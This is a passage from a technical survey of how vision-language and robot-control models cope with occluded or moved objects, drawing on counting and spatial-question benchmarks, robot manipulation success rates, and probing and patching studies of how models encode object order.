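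For a true count $y$ and an answer $\hat y$, the error is

$$100\times\frac{|y-\hat y|}{y+\hat y}.$$

GPT-4o counted 23 bottle caps in a picture with 19. Dividing the difference between the two counts by their sum gives an error of 4/42, or 9.5%. A reply without a usable number counts as a 100% error.

In April 2025, Pothiraj and colleagues reported these average errors, in percent:

| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Generated, no box | Generated, with box |
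|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo-7B | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Average | 21.1 | 27.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

In CAPTURe, covering some of the objects to be counted with a box raised the models' average error by 6.3 percentage points on photographs and 4.9 on generated pictures. Three students new to the task had errors of only 3.8% on a sample of the covered photographs and 0.9% on a sample of the covered generated pictures. But the models' error on photographs without the box was already more than three-quarters of their error with it, so CAPTURe measures ordinary counting at least as much as inference about hidden objects.

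Pothiraj and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model and condition separately, so the two versions of a picture sometimes came with different instructions. GPT-4o's rise of 1.4 points on photographs is small enough that the change of wording might explain it. Incoherent replies also affected the scores. When the researchers let the models try again after such a reply, Molmo's error on unobstructed generated pictures fell from 8.4% to 2.9%. The average effect of the box remained similar, at 5.8 points on photographs and 5.5 on generated pictures.

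In a picture with 61 objects, 14 of them hidden, a program that counted the visible ones perfectly and ignored the rest would answer 47, an error of 13%. GPT-4o's average error was 14.8%. Pothiraj and colleagues tested such a program, CountGD, on 149 photographs that it had not seen in training. Its error rose from 3.2% to 10.3% when they added the box, a larger increase than the VLMs' average, but it still beat all four of them. Giving CountGD's count to the VLMs helped them considerably, but they still did worse than CountGD alone, so on balance their guesses about the hidden part increased the error.

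*Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) presented a specialised counting model that also predicts objects hidden behind an obstacle. On CAPTURe's photographs, the model's average miscount was 29% smaller than CountGD's.

### What the models gained from being told the positions

Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models a written list of coordinates with each obstructed photograph. One version listed only the visible objects. The other listed every object, including those behind the box. The average errors were:

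| Information | GPT-4o | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed photograph only | 14.8 | 32.9 | 29.3 | 25.7 |
| With visible positions | 9.2 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| With all positions | 2.9 | 17.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The full list, which gave the models both the visible and the hidden positions, lowered the average error by 15.7 points. The 7.3-point difference between this list and the one with only the visible positions is a better estimate of the effect of supplying the hidden ones. The 10 points of error that remained with the full list are errors in counting its items, since it leaves nothing to infer.

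When given only the positions of the visible objects, with a box still hiding part of the scene, the three models had a lower average error (17.3%) than on the unobstructed photographs (19.5%). Finding and counting the visible objects evidently caused these 2024 models more trouble than the box did.

The four models could often recognise the pattern. When asked whether the generated objects formed a rectangle, triangle or circle, they were right 80% of the time without the box and 69% with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 5 points and Qwen2-VL's by 2. When counting, however, GPT-4o too often gave totals such as 8, 9, 10 and 12, which are common group sizes, and InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL favoured 5 and 10. Familiar numbers may have influenced these totals when the models should have continued the pattern.

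When models were asked how many objects were *behind* the box, their average error was 57.9%, ranging from 26.1% for GPT-4o to 96.8% for Molmo. Part of this increase comes from the formula, which gives a higher percentage for the same miscount when the numbers are smaller. Answering 17 instead of 14 is an error of 9.7%, while answering 64 instead of 61 is an error of only 2.4%. Molmo's error is close to the maximum, which a model gets if it answers zero or gives no number, so Molmo probably failed to do the task at all.

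### Answering when the target is out of sight

CAPTURe avoids random piles of coins because nobody could infer how many lie behind the box. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included questions that the view leaves open. They generated rooms with Holodeck, a system in which GPT-4o chooses and arranges the furniture from a short description such as "a kitchen". Because the program knows every object's position, it can build an obstruction to order:

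1. It scores each object by how close it is to the centre of the view and how large it looks.
2. It keeps up to three of the best-scoring objects per room, and only those that are the sole member of their category, so that "the armchair" can only mean one object.
3. It places another object on the line between the camera and the target. This object must be nearer to the camera, with a minimum gap to the target. It must also stay inside the room and may not pass through walls or furniture.

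Across the 240 rooms, the target is partly hidden in 618 views and fully hidden in 434. The questions cover whether the target is visible, where it is relative to another object, which of the two is nearer, and which is larger.

A model can fail by answering an unanswerable question or by declining an answerable one. Zhang and colleagues report the first error directly. The second follows from the precision and recall of the models' "cannot determine" replies, given that 22% of the questions were unanswerable:

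| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 49% | 9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 92% | 2% |

Gemini-3.0-Flash best distinguished the two kinds of question, declining unanswerable questions 42 percentage points more often than answerable ones. GPT-4o's difference was 39 points, so its refusals were at least partly selective. GPT-5.4, the only model in the group from 2026, rarely declined either kind. It answered 79% of the unanswerable questions, slightly more than random guessing would.

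These differences may overstate how well the models notice missing evidence, because questions about visibility are always answerable, and the type of question therefore gives a clue. A model could produce the same pattern without looking at the picture if it declined at a fixed rate on questions about position, distance and size, and never on those about visibility. It is safer to measure how often a model declines as more of the target is hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to decline more often as less of the target remained in view, but the increase was weak and varied between models. Some seldom declined even when less than 5% of the target was visible.

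The models did well on the visibility questions, so many could evidently tell that the target was hidden but still gave its position. These responses are sometimes consistent, because a hidden object's position can be inferred. Suppose a question asks whether the ottoman is left or right of the lamp. If the wording implies that an ottoman is within the camera's field of view, and the only thing large enough to hide it is a cabinet on the left, then "left" is a reasonable inference. Zhang and colleagues treat such questions as unanswerable, and they report no human score to show how often people agree.

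### Later tests of when models decline

*VB* tested nine VLMs between January and March 2026, including newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It uses photographs in which someone physically changed one thing, for example by moving an obstacle off a room number. The model has to judge whether a claim such as "the room number is clearly visible" is true, or decline to answer. All 300 questions in the main score have a definite answer, so the model never needs to decline, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 14 times and GPT-5 78 times.

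GPT-5 declined 26% of answerable questions in *VB*, while its smaller relative GPT-5-mini declined about 1% in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The two tests differ in their prompts as well as their models and pictures. The *VB* prompt tells the model not to guess, whereas the prompt from Zhang and colleagues merely allows it to choose "cannot determine" if the evidence is insufficient. A refusal rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

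For scenes where a model correctly rejected the claim about the first photograph, *VB* also measured how often the model accepted the claim after the change made it true. GPT-4o did so in 80% of these scenes, GPT-5 in 79%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 57% and Qwen3-VL-8B in 31%. This ranking may not apply to hidden objects, because only 20 of the 100 scenes concern occlusion and *VB* doesn't score them separately. The other scenes vary factors such as distance, lighting and gaze.

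Models seem more likely to decline to answer when the missing evidence is conspicuous. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on videos of simple physical events. They declined 27.0% of the time in three scenarios where an object visibly blocked the view, but only 4.9% of the time in twelve where it was less obvious that the outcome could not be inferred. The highest rate, 41%, was for a race between two balls inside a tunnel. *LegendBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with legends that explain a figure's symbols. Models sometimes noticed when the whole legend was missing, but usually still guessed when only the entry they needed was missing.

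### Telling missing evidence from poor inference

If the evidence is missing, a better model would decline and ask for another view. If the evidence is there and the model misses it, a better model would answer. An average score on hidden objects mixes these cases, and it also includes questions that the model couldn't have answered with everything in plain view. Testing the same scene without the obstacle, and asking people about the obstructed picture, separates them:

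| Model, clear view | People, obstructed view | Model, obstructed view | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Unclear, because the model fails even without the obstacle |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Poor use of the visible part, or poor inference from it |
| Right | Right | Declines | Unnecessary caution |
| Right | Cannot tell | Gives an answer | Failure to notice that evidence is missing |

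CAPTURe has both of these controls. It also gives models a list of the visible objects' coordinates, which shows how much of the error disappears when they no longer have to find those objects. O-Bench has a human score but no results for the same questions on the original, unobstructed photographs. Those results would show how many of the description errors were related to occlusion.

An obstacle can also lower accuracy without hiding anything relevant, by distracting the model or making the picture look odd. A tester can check for this by moving the obstacle to cover an equal area of background instead. If accuracy falls as much as before, covering part of the target did not cause the drop.

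Tests should also vary the picture and the wording separately. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* changes either the question or the video for the same item, which shows whether a model declines to answer because of the video's content or the question's wording.

Labels such as "hidden" and "visible" can be wrong. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) tests whether models can identify which blocks a figure behind a partition can see. It discards scenes with a partly hidden block and keeps the rest only if a second, independently written program gives every block the same label. The same check would work for objects hidden from the camera.

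A tester can use a renderer to prove that a question about a fully hidden object is unanswerable. The tester puts an ottoman behind one end of a wide cabinet, renders the room, then slides the ottoman to the other end and renders the room again. If the two pictures are identical, including shadows and reflections, but the correct answers differ, no model can get both right from the picture alone. If the answer is the same wherever the ottoman could be hidden, the question can be answered by elimination, and the answer key should not be "cannot determine".

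## Robots that act on what they see

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. If someone slides the bowl 20 cm to the left, a VLM asked for the bowl's colour should give the same answer as before, but the robot has to move its arm to a different place. If someone instead puts a cereal box at the far end of the table, the old movement still works.

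A robot that fails a task after a bowl has been moved may not have located the bowl, may have located it but reached for the old spot, or may have reached it and dropped it. Most tests record only whether the robot completed the task, so they don't distinguish failures of seeing from failures of acting. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so the robot may correct an early mistake or make it worse.

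### Success before and after a layout change

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm does things like put a can of soup in a basket. Its four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each. As Singh and Kanjilal point out in *RageVLA* (2026), the training data contains 50 demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of these tasks: layout, camera, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. A layout change either adds objects from a stock of 416 or moves and turns the target. A moved target keeps any relation that identifies it, so "the black bowl next to the cookie box" stays next to the box. The added objects are ordinary items. Printed patches designed to confuse a robot and signs with written instructions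 need separate tests, because their effect comes from what is printed on them.

In October 2025, Fei and colleagues reported these success rates, in percent:

| Model | Original layout | Changed layout | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera | 95.3 | 72.3 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together | 97.6 | 73.2 | 24.4 |
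| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 23.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 15.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 63.9 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 |

The average drop is 30 points, about half the drop from changing the camera (62) or the robot's starting pose (60). The final benchmark is slightly harder because Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve. OpenVLA-OFT scores 74.2% on its 1,525 layout tasks, compared with 77.1% on the earlier version.

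Some newer models do better on these tasks. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 85.8% for π0.5, the successor to π0. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 82.1% for a model that expresses movements in a local frame of reference instead of in fixed world coordinates.

### Added objects and moved targets

Fei and colleagues also scored the two kinds of layout change separately. They report that added objects lowered success only marginally for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target lowered it greatly. They conclude that the models rely on memorised positions instead of understanding what the objects are.

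UniVLA fits this description only if the two kinds of change were not equally common. If it still succeeded on 90% of the tasks with added objects, those tasks must have made up less than 40% of the layout tasks, because its success rate across all layout tasks was 34.3%.

A low success rate after the target is moved doesn't prove that a model has memorised positions, because the model might see the target but lack the skill to reach it there. Success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, so the models don't simply replay a recorded movement.

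Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in November 2026 by recording where the gripper first closed. They used scenes from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) in which the target swaps places with another object. In earlier tests on that benchmark, models with over 90% success on LIBERO mostly failed after such changes. On its Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

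On five tasks from the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, TurboVLA, π0 and π0-FAST closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position, where another object now stood. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the target in 42 of 200 attempts. This strongly supports the explanation that the models memorised positions, because a model that merely couldn't grasp in a new place would be more likely to fumble near the target than to return to the old position.

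To find out what triggers the memory, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place that the scene's original task required. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, although it was somewhere else in this one. The scene seems to trigger the memory in the first three models, and the instruction seems to trigger it in the other three.

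But π0.5 still locates the object after it moves. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the attention from the bottle's name in the instruction shifted towards its new position. When they blocked the image features from drawing on the instruction, reaches to moved targets fell from 29 of 200 to none. (This count is stricter than the earlier 42, because it excludes places where another task's target had stood.) When they blocked the part that generates movements from reading the instruction directly, reaches rose to 64. So π0.5 uses what it sees to guide the arm, but the remembered position usually has more influence.

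Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the visual signal in π0.5 and suppressed the direct effect of the instruction while the model was running, without retraining it. On the full Object suite with swapped positions, the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The model could therefore already make many of the movements it had previously failed to make.

### Reaching the target and finishing the task

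In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to six new positions each and left their old places empty. The first number in each cell is the percentage of attempts in which the gripper first closed on the target, and the second is the percentage in which the robot completed the task:

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 / 47.5 | 55 / 57.5 | 24 / 6 |
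| π0-FAST | 80 / 17.5 | 50 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

After the shortest moves, π0.5 reached the target every time but completed fewer than half of the tasks, so all of those failures came after the gripper had reached the right object. (At 20–30 cm its success rate is slightly higher than its reach rate, which is possible because a robot can miss at first and try again.)

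OpenVLA-OFT almost never reached a moved target in this experiment, yet it scored 72.6% on the LIBERO-Plus layout tasks in the same study. Many of those tasks evidently don't require the arm to move to a very different position. A high layout score on LIBERO-Plus is therefore weak evidence that a robot can reach an object that has been moved.

Another way to separate seeing from acting is to tell the robot where the object is. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) built w²VLA, which processes an object's location separately from the skill to perform on it. Normally, w²VLA locates the named object using a heatmap from an image-text model with fixed weights. This fails for some LIBERO objects because they don't look like what they represent (the cream cheese is a plain blue box), so for this test the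 researchers took the locations from the simulator.

In results published in June 2026, w²VLA's success rate fell from 88.6% to 67.3% on the LIBERO-Plus layout tasks, even though the model had a heatmap showing where the target was in the image. The same paper cites a drop from 96.9% to 86.0% for π0.5, which had no heatmap. Failure to find the target in the image can't explain much of w²VLA's 21-point drop, so most of it probably comes from turning the location into a movement. The heatmap doesn't show how far away the object is. The comparison with π0.5 is weak evidence about the value of separating location from skill, since π0.5 is about 60 times larger and was trained extensively on other robot data.

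### Training on rearranged scenes

Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Success on the layout tasks rose from 68.7% to 77.6%, with the largest gain on the Long suite (from 61.0% to 80.3%).

None of the new training scenes had a moved target. Fei and colleagues made the scenes by replaying recorded movements in altered layouts and keeping the runs that succeeded, but a recorded movement takes the arm to the target's old position. The layout examples therefore taught the model to cope with added objects, not to follow a moved target. They also compared the further-trained model with the original, not with a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary scenes.

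Singh and Kanjilal found a way to generate training runs with moved targets. They divide each demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping an object, and record the gripper's path relative to that object. If $T_o$ is the object's original position and orientation, $\tilde T_o$ the new one and $T_e$ the gripper's recorded pose, the new gripper pose is

$$\tilde T_e=\tilde T_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e.$$

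In RageVLA, the gripper approaches an object the same way wherever the object stands. The runs were simulated again, and only the 132,610 that succeeded were kept for training. A separate vision network also gives the model a list of the objects and their positions.

In November 2026, the company that developed RageVLA reported that the model succeeded in 86.5% of 200 attempts with the target 28 cm from its usual place. When the company shuffled the object positions given to the model but left the camera images correct, success on LIBERO's Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model was relying on those positions. But the vision network learned LIBERO's objects from the simulator's exact labels, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have. The results also come from a single training run, by the developer itself.

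### Two changes at once

In a real room, an object's position and the lighting may both change. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 trials for each combination. Let $D_i$ be 1 if change $i$ is present and 0 if not, and let $Y=1$ mean that the robot succeeds. They measure interaction by $\mathrm{Cov}(D_i,D_j\mid Y=1)$, the covariance between the two changes among successful trials. The success rate is $s_{00}$ with neither change, $s_{10}$ with only change $i$, $s_{01}$ with only change $j$, and $s_{11}$ with both.

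To calculate it, imagine equal numbers of trials in the four conditions and keep only the successes. If $S=s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}$, both changes are present in a share $s_{11}/S$ of the successes, change $i$ in $(s_{10}+s_{11})/S$, and change $j$ in $(s_{01}+s_{11})/S$. The covariance is therefore

$$\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

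The last step multiplies $s_{11}$ by the four terms of $S$, after which three of the products cancel.

Suppose a robot's success rate is 0.95 with neither change, 0.75 and 0.60 with each change alone, and 0.40 with both. Then $S=2.70$, and the measure is $(0.38-0.45)/7.29$, or about −0.01. The scale is compressed, so a value this small is not necessarily negligible. Even if the robot never succeeded with both changes, the measure would be only −0.085.

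Fei and colleagues interpret a negative value as extra difficulty beyond the independent effects of the two changes. This interpretation holds only if "independent" means that each change removes a fixed *share* of the successes, because the measure is negative whenever $s_{11}$ is below $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, which is 0.47 in this example. In percentage points, however, the changes lower the success rate by 20 and 35 separately and by 55 together, so there is no extra loss.

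The same ambiguity affects the real results. The table compares the success rate for a layout change plus one other change with both predictions, using the 97.1% from the main test as the rate with no changes:

| Combined with a new layout | Prediction if shares multiply | Prediction if losses add | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 63.4% | 60.4% | 57.0% |
| Lighting | 60.7% | 56.8% | 57.2% |
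| Camera | 42.3% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| Robot's starting pose | 28.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% |
| Image noise | 52.8% | 46.2% | 44.6% |

All five results are below the multiplied prediction, and the gap is statistically significant for every pair except layout and lighting ($p=0.27$). When the separate losses are added instead, only background and noise together did worse than predicted. Fei and colleagues interpret the consistent shortfall from the multiplied prediction as a sign that the model's internal representations are entangled, but a shortfall can also occur when the losses add up.

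### Objects hidden from the robot's camera

*LIBERO-Occ*, from June 2026, tests robots when an obstacle hides part of the object they must pick up, the place where they must put it, or both. A program puts the obstacle on the line between the camera and the target, and rejects scenes in which the obstacle hides too little or almost everything, or collides with another object. The program also replays the original demonstration in each scene and keeps the scene only if the task still succeeds, which leaves 2,000 scenes.

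All the models in this comparison saw only the view from the front camera, without the usual extra camera on the robot's wrist. Their success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Original LIBERO | All obstructed scenes | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
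| π0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |
| Viewpoint imagination | 90.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 91.3 | 35.4 |

(This UniVLA is a different model from the one in LIBERO-Plus, despite the name.)

Hiding the object reduced success more than hiding the destination, probably because a grasp has to be more precise than a placement. Some of the difference may come from the mix of tasks, since the five existing models succeeded on 16 to 23% of the obstructed scenes in the Long suite, compared with 64 to 79% in the Object suite.

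On the Object suite, the performance of most existing models dropped sharply between light and heavy occlusion, and on the Goal suite, the performance of several collapsed under heavy occlusion. These labels are relative to each suite. Light refers to the quarter of its scenes where the target is least hidden, and heavy to the quarter where it is most hidden. A target that is 50% hidden therefore counts as light in the Spatial suite but medium in the Goal suite.

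If the recorded movement still works in the replay check, the target must be at or very near its usual place, so a robot could succeed by repeating the demonstration without any visual input. The five existing models nevertheless lost 31 to 52 points. They may have memorised positions, but they apparently still need a familiar view to use them.

A wrist camera can often see behind the obstacle. Removing the camera lowered the models' scores by 2 to 8 points in the original scenes and by 22 to 46 points in the obstructed ones. The obstacle is there with or without the camera, so much of the drop must come from the missing view rather than from the obstacle blocking the arm.

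The viewpoint-imagination method is meant to replace the wrist camera with a generated image. The model first learns to generate the wrist camera's view from the front camera's image, then learns to choose movements from both images. It beat UniVLA, the strongest existing model in this test, by 8 points. Using a real wrist image instead of the generated one raised its success rate from 65.1% to 74.0%.

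In a smaller test, success fell from 65% to 36% without the initial training in drawing views. It fell to zero when the second stage left out training in drawing, because the model stopped producing valid images. Giving the generated images to UniVLA raised its success from 55% to 62%, so another model can use the information in them.

But a generated picture can't reveal anything that the front camera didn't capture. The method has to predict what lies behind the obstacle, and in these scenes predicting the usual place is nearly always right. Testing it with targets that are both hidden and moved would show how much its predictions depend on the visible part and how much on memory.

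### Questions about robot scenes

Some of these failures may begin in the VLMs that VLAs build on. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested 16 VLMs on scenes like those a robot might encounter. The models answered multiple-choice questions or marked objects and places in the image, and did not control a robot. One group of images is difficult because of its geometry. Accuracy in June 2026, in percent, included:

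| Model | All images | Partly hidden | Bent or folded | Stacked | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 | 58.3 | 26.9 | 21.8 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.8 | 58.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32.9 | 46.9 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 24.3 |

All 16 models scored above their own average on partly hidden objects and below it on the other three kinds of geometry. The categories contain different images and may contain different proportions of each task, so these scores don't show that partly hidden objects are easy. The models scored 9 to 45% on marking targets and 63 to 80% on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, so a category with more marking tasks would look harder.

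Comparing results within each task is safer. Wu and colleagues found that difficult geometry generally hurt performance more than difficult materials, viewpoints or lighting when models had to mark a target, mark a place to put something or answer a spatial question. Planning questions did not follow this pattern. The researchers limited replies to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning and may have lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 in particular.

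Qwen3-VL-4B then identified what made each image difficult, and an image editor tried to correct it. Accuracy over all the images rose from 43.2% to 49.0%.

### Evidence from real robots

Nearly all the robot-control results above come from simulators, but Tsagkas and colleagues also tested w²VLA, π0.5 and an earlier model called OTTER on a real SO-101 robot arm. Each of four scenarios had two objects on a table and a separate skill for each object, such as rotating a carrot by 90 degrees. The researchers recorded 16 demonstrations per skill with the objects in varied positions, and varied the positions again in every test.

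A robot could earn one point each for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. On skill-object combinations from training, all three models averaged 94 to 96% of the available points. So even π0.5 can adjust to different object positions when its training includes such variation, although the test positions may have been close to those in the demonstrations.

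When the researchers swapped the skills, average scores fell to 38% for π0.5 and 31% for OTTER, while w²VLA scored 92%. When told to rotate a banana that they had only learned to push back, π0.5 and OTTER usually chose the banana but pushed it back instead of rotating it.

Tsagkas and colleagues then added three to five other objects to one scenario and tested w²VLA again. Its score on the trained combinations fell by 16.6 points, and its rate of successful contact with the target fell from 100% to 66.7% of trials. The size of the drop is uncertain because each combination had only six trials. The robot seems to have identified the right object but failed to grasp it, since the heatmap still pointed to that object and the typical mistake was an imprecise grasp, such as closing the gripper in mid-air.

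## How layout is represented inside the models

A VLM can fail even though one part of the network holds an object's correct location, as w²VLA did when it missed its grasp. Accuracy scores can't show this, so researchers also measure and change the models' internal activity. Most of these methods require access to the model's internal values, so the results below come almost entirely from open models with up to about 35 billion parameters.

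### From patches to an answer

Most open VLMs process a picture in three stages. For Qwen2-VL-7B and a picture 336 pixels wide and high, they are:

1. Like CLIP, the vision encoder computes a list of numbers for each small patch of the picture. The patches exchange information over many layers, so the numbers for one patch also come to depend on the rest of the picture.
2. A projector merges neighbouring patches and converts them into tokens of the kind the language model uses for words. This leaves a 12 by 12 grid of picture tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.
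3. The language model passes the picture tokens and the question through 28 layers, then uses the numbers at the last token to choose the first word of the answer.

A vision-language model has to solve the binding problem, which means keeping track of which attributes and which position belong to each object. Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right. A model that stored only "red, green, blue, left, middle, right" would store the same list if the red and blue squares traded places, so it couldn't tell which square is on the left.

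### Probing and patching

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as an object's position, from another model's activations $h$, the numbers that model computes while processing an input. The simplest kind computes $\hat y=Wh+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from pictures whose correct answers are known. If the probe also succeeds on new pictures, the activations contain enough information to determine the property, though the VLM may never use that information.

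Patching, the technique Song and colleagues used to trace left-right swaps, tests whether it does. For a model $f$, an original input $x$ and a second input $x'$, the patched answer is

$$\hat y_{\text{patched}}=f\big(x;\,h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell(x')\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$. Researchers copy these activations from the run on $x'$ into the run on $x$. If the answer changes as expected from the copied information, those activations affect the answer.

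### Two sources of order

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (March 2026) used patching to find where a model gets its information about the order of objects. They tested Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the researchers asked each model for the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one.

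Take the red, green and blue squares again, with a question about the square to the left of the green one. The answer is "red". A second picture has other colours and a question about the right-hand square, whose colour is black. Cui and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer | Answer after patching | What the copied activations carried |
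|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The position "third" |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour itself |

"Blue" is the colour of the third square in the *original* picture, but it is not the correct answer to either question. The copied activations must therefore have specified a position, not a colour. The model apparently works out which position the question is about, then retrieves the colour there. All five models showed this sequence, although at different layers.

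To find where the position information comes from, the researchers trained probes on the picture tokens as they leave the projector, before the language model processes them. The probes learned from 90 pictures to tell whether a token belonged to the first, second or third object, and were almost perfect on 30 new ones. When the researchers applied the same probes to the empty background, the predictions formed vertical strips. The probes also classified background tokens above and below the left-hand square as "left".

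If the squares stay in fixed positions, such strips might reflect only where each patch is. Cui and colleagues separated position from order by shifting the row of squares so that the same spot held the last square in one picture and the first in another. They found that the vision encoder represents both absolute position and relative order.

A patching experiment then tested whether the strips matter. Suppose the first picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second has red and blue swapped. The researchers replaced the strip around the red square in the first picture with the strip around the red square in the second, and did the same for blue. Each square kept its colour, but the red and blue squares now carried each other's position information. Qwen2-VL-7B's answer to "left of green" switched from red to blue. When the researchers replaced only the tokens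 that showed the squares, the answer did not reliably change.

This shows that the order information extends beyond the objects, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that patching only the objects' picture tokens had a weak effect. But the strips are much larger than the squares. If they run the full height of the picture, the two strips contain 96 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 144 picture tokens, while the two squares contain eight. So the experiment doesn't show which parts of the background matter, or whether a much smaller area would be enough.

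The second source of order is the language model. To isolate it, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, and Gemma's from 98% to 57%. Guessing would give 33%, so the models could still recover some of the order, perhaps from the tokens' positions in the sequence. Patching the squares alone now changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but only in layers 11 to 20, which suggests that the language model builds its own order information there.

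Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source and the language model is a backup, but Pixtral doesn't fit this description. Patching its strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, where the backup operates, and removing the encoder's order information didn't consistently lower its accuracy. Cui and colleagues suggest that Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly because the signal from its encoder is missing. However, Pixtral made no errors on the synthetic pictures in Song and colleagues' study, so the small pictures or one-token answers in the squares test may also have contributed to its low score.

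### Strengthening the order signal in photographs

If weak order information causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on COCO photographs with questions about whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. A model had to answer correctly with the two options in either order, so guessing would give 25%. To every picture token $e_t$, they added the direction $p_i$ that the probe had learned for each position $i$:

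$$e_t\leftarrow e_t+\alpha_i\,p_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ sets the strength. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions.

These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the strength that worked best for each question. The accuracies after the change (82% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma) equal the original accuracy plus the corrected failures, without subtracting correct answers that the change might spoil. When the researchers chose one strength in advance and applied it to new failures, it corrected 18 of 52 for Qwen and 15 of 62 for Gemma, compared with 9 and 7 for random directions. On Gemma's left-right questions, it corrected only two more than random directions did (9 compared with 7).

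It is also unclear why the method strengthens order. As printed, the formula adds the same numbers to every token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right stays the same. Later layers may respond to the shift in some other way. The probe directions correct more errors than random ones, but this is weaker evidence about the cause than the strip experiment.

### Pictures that enter the language model more than once

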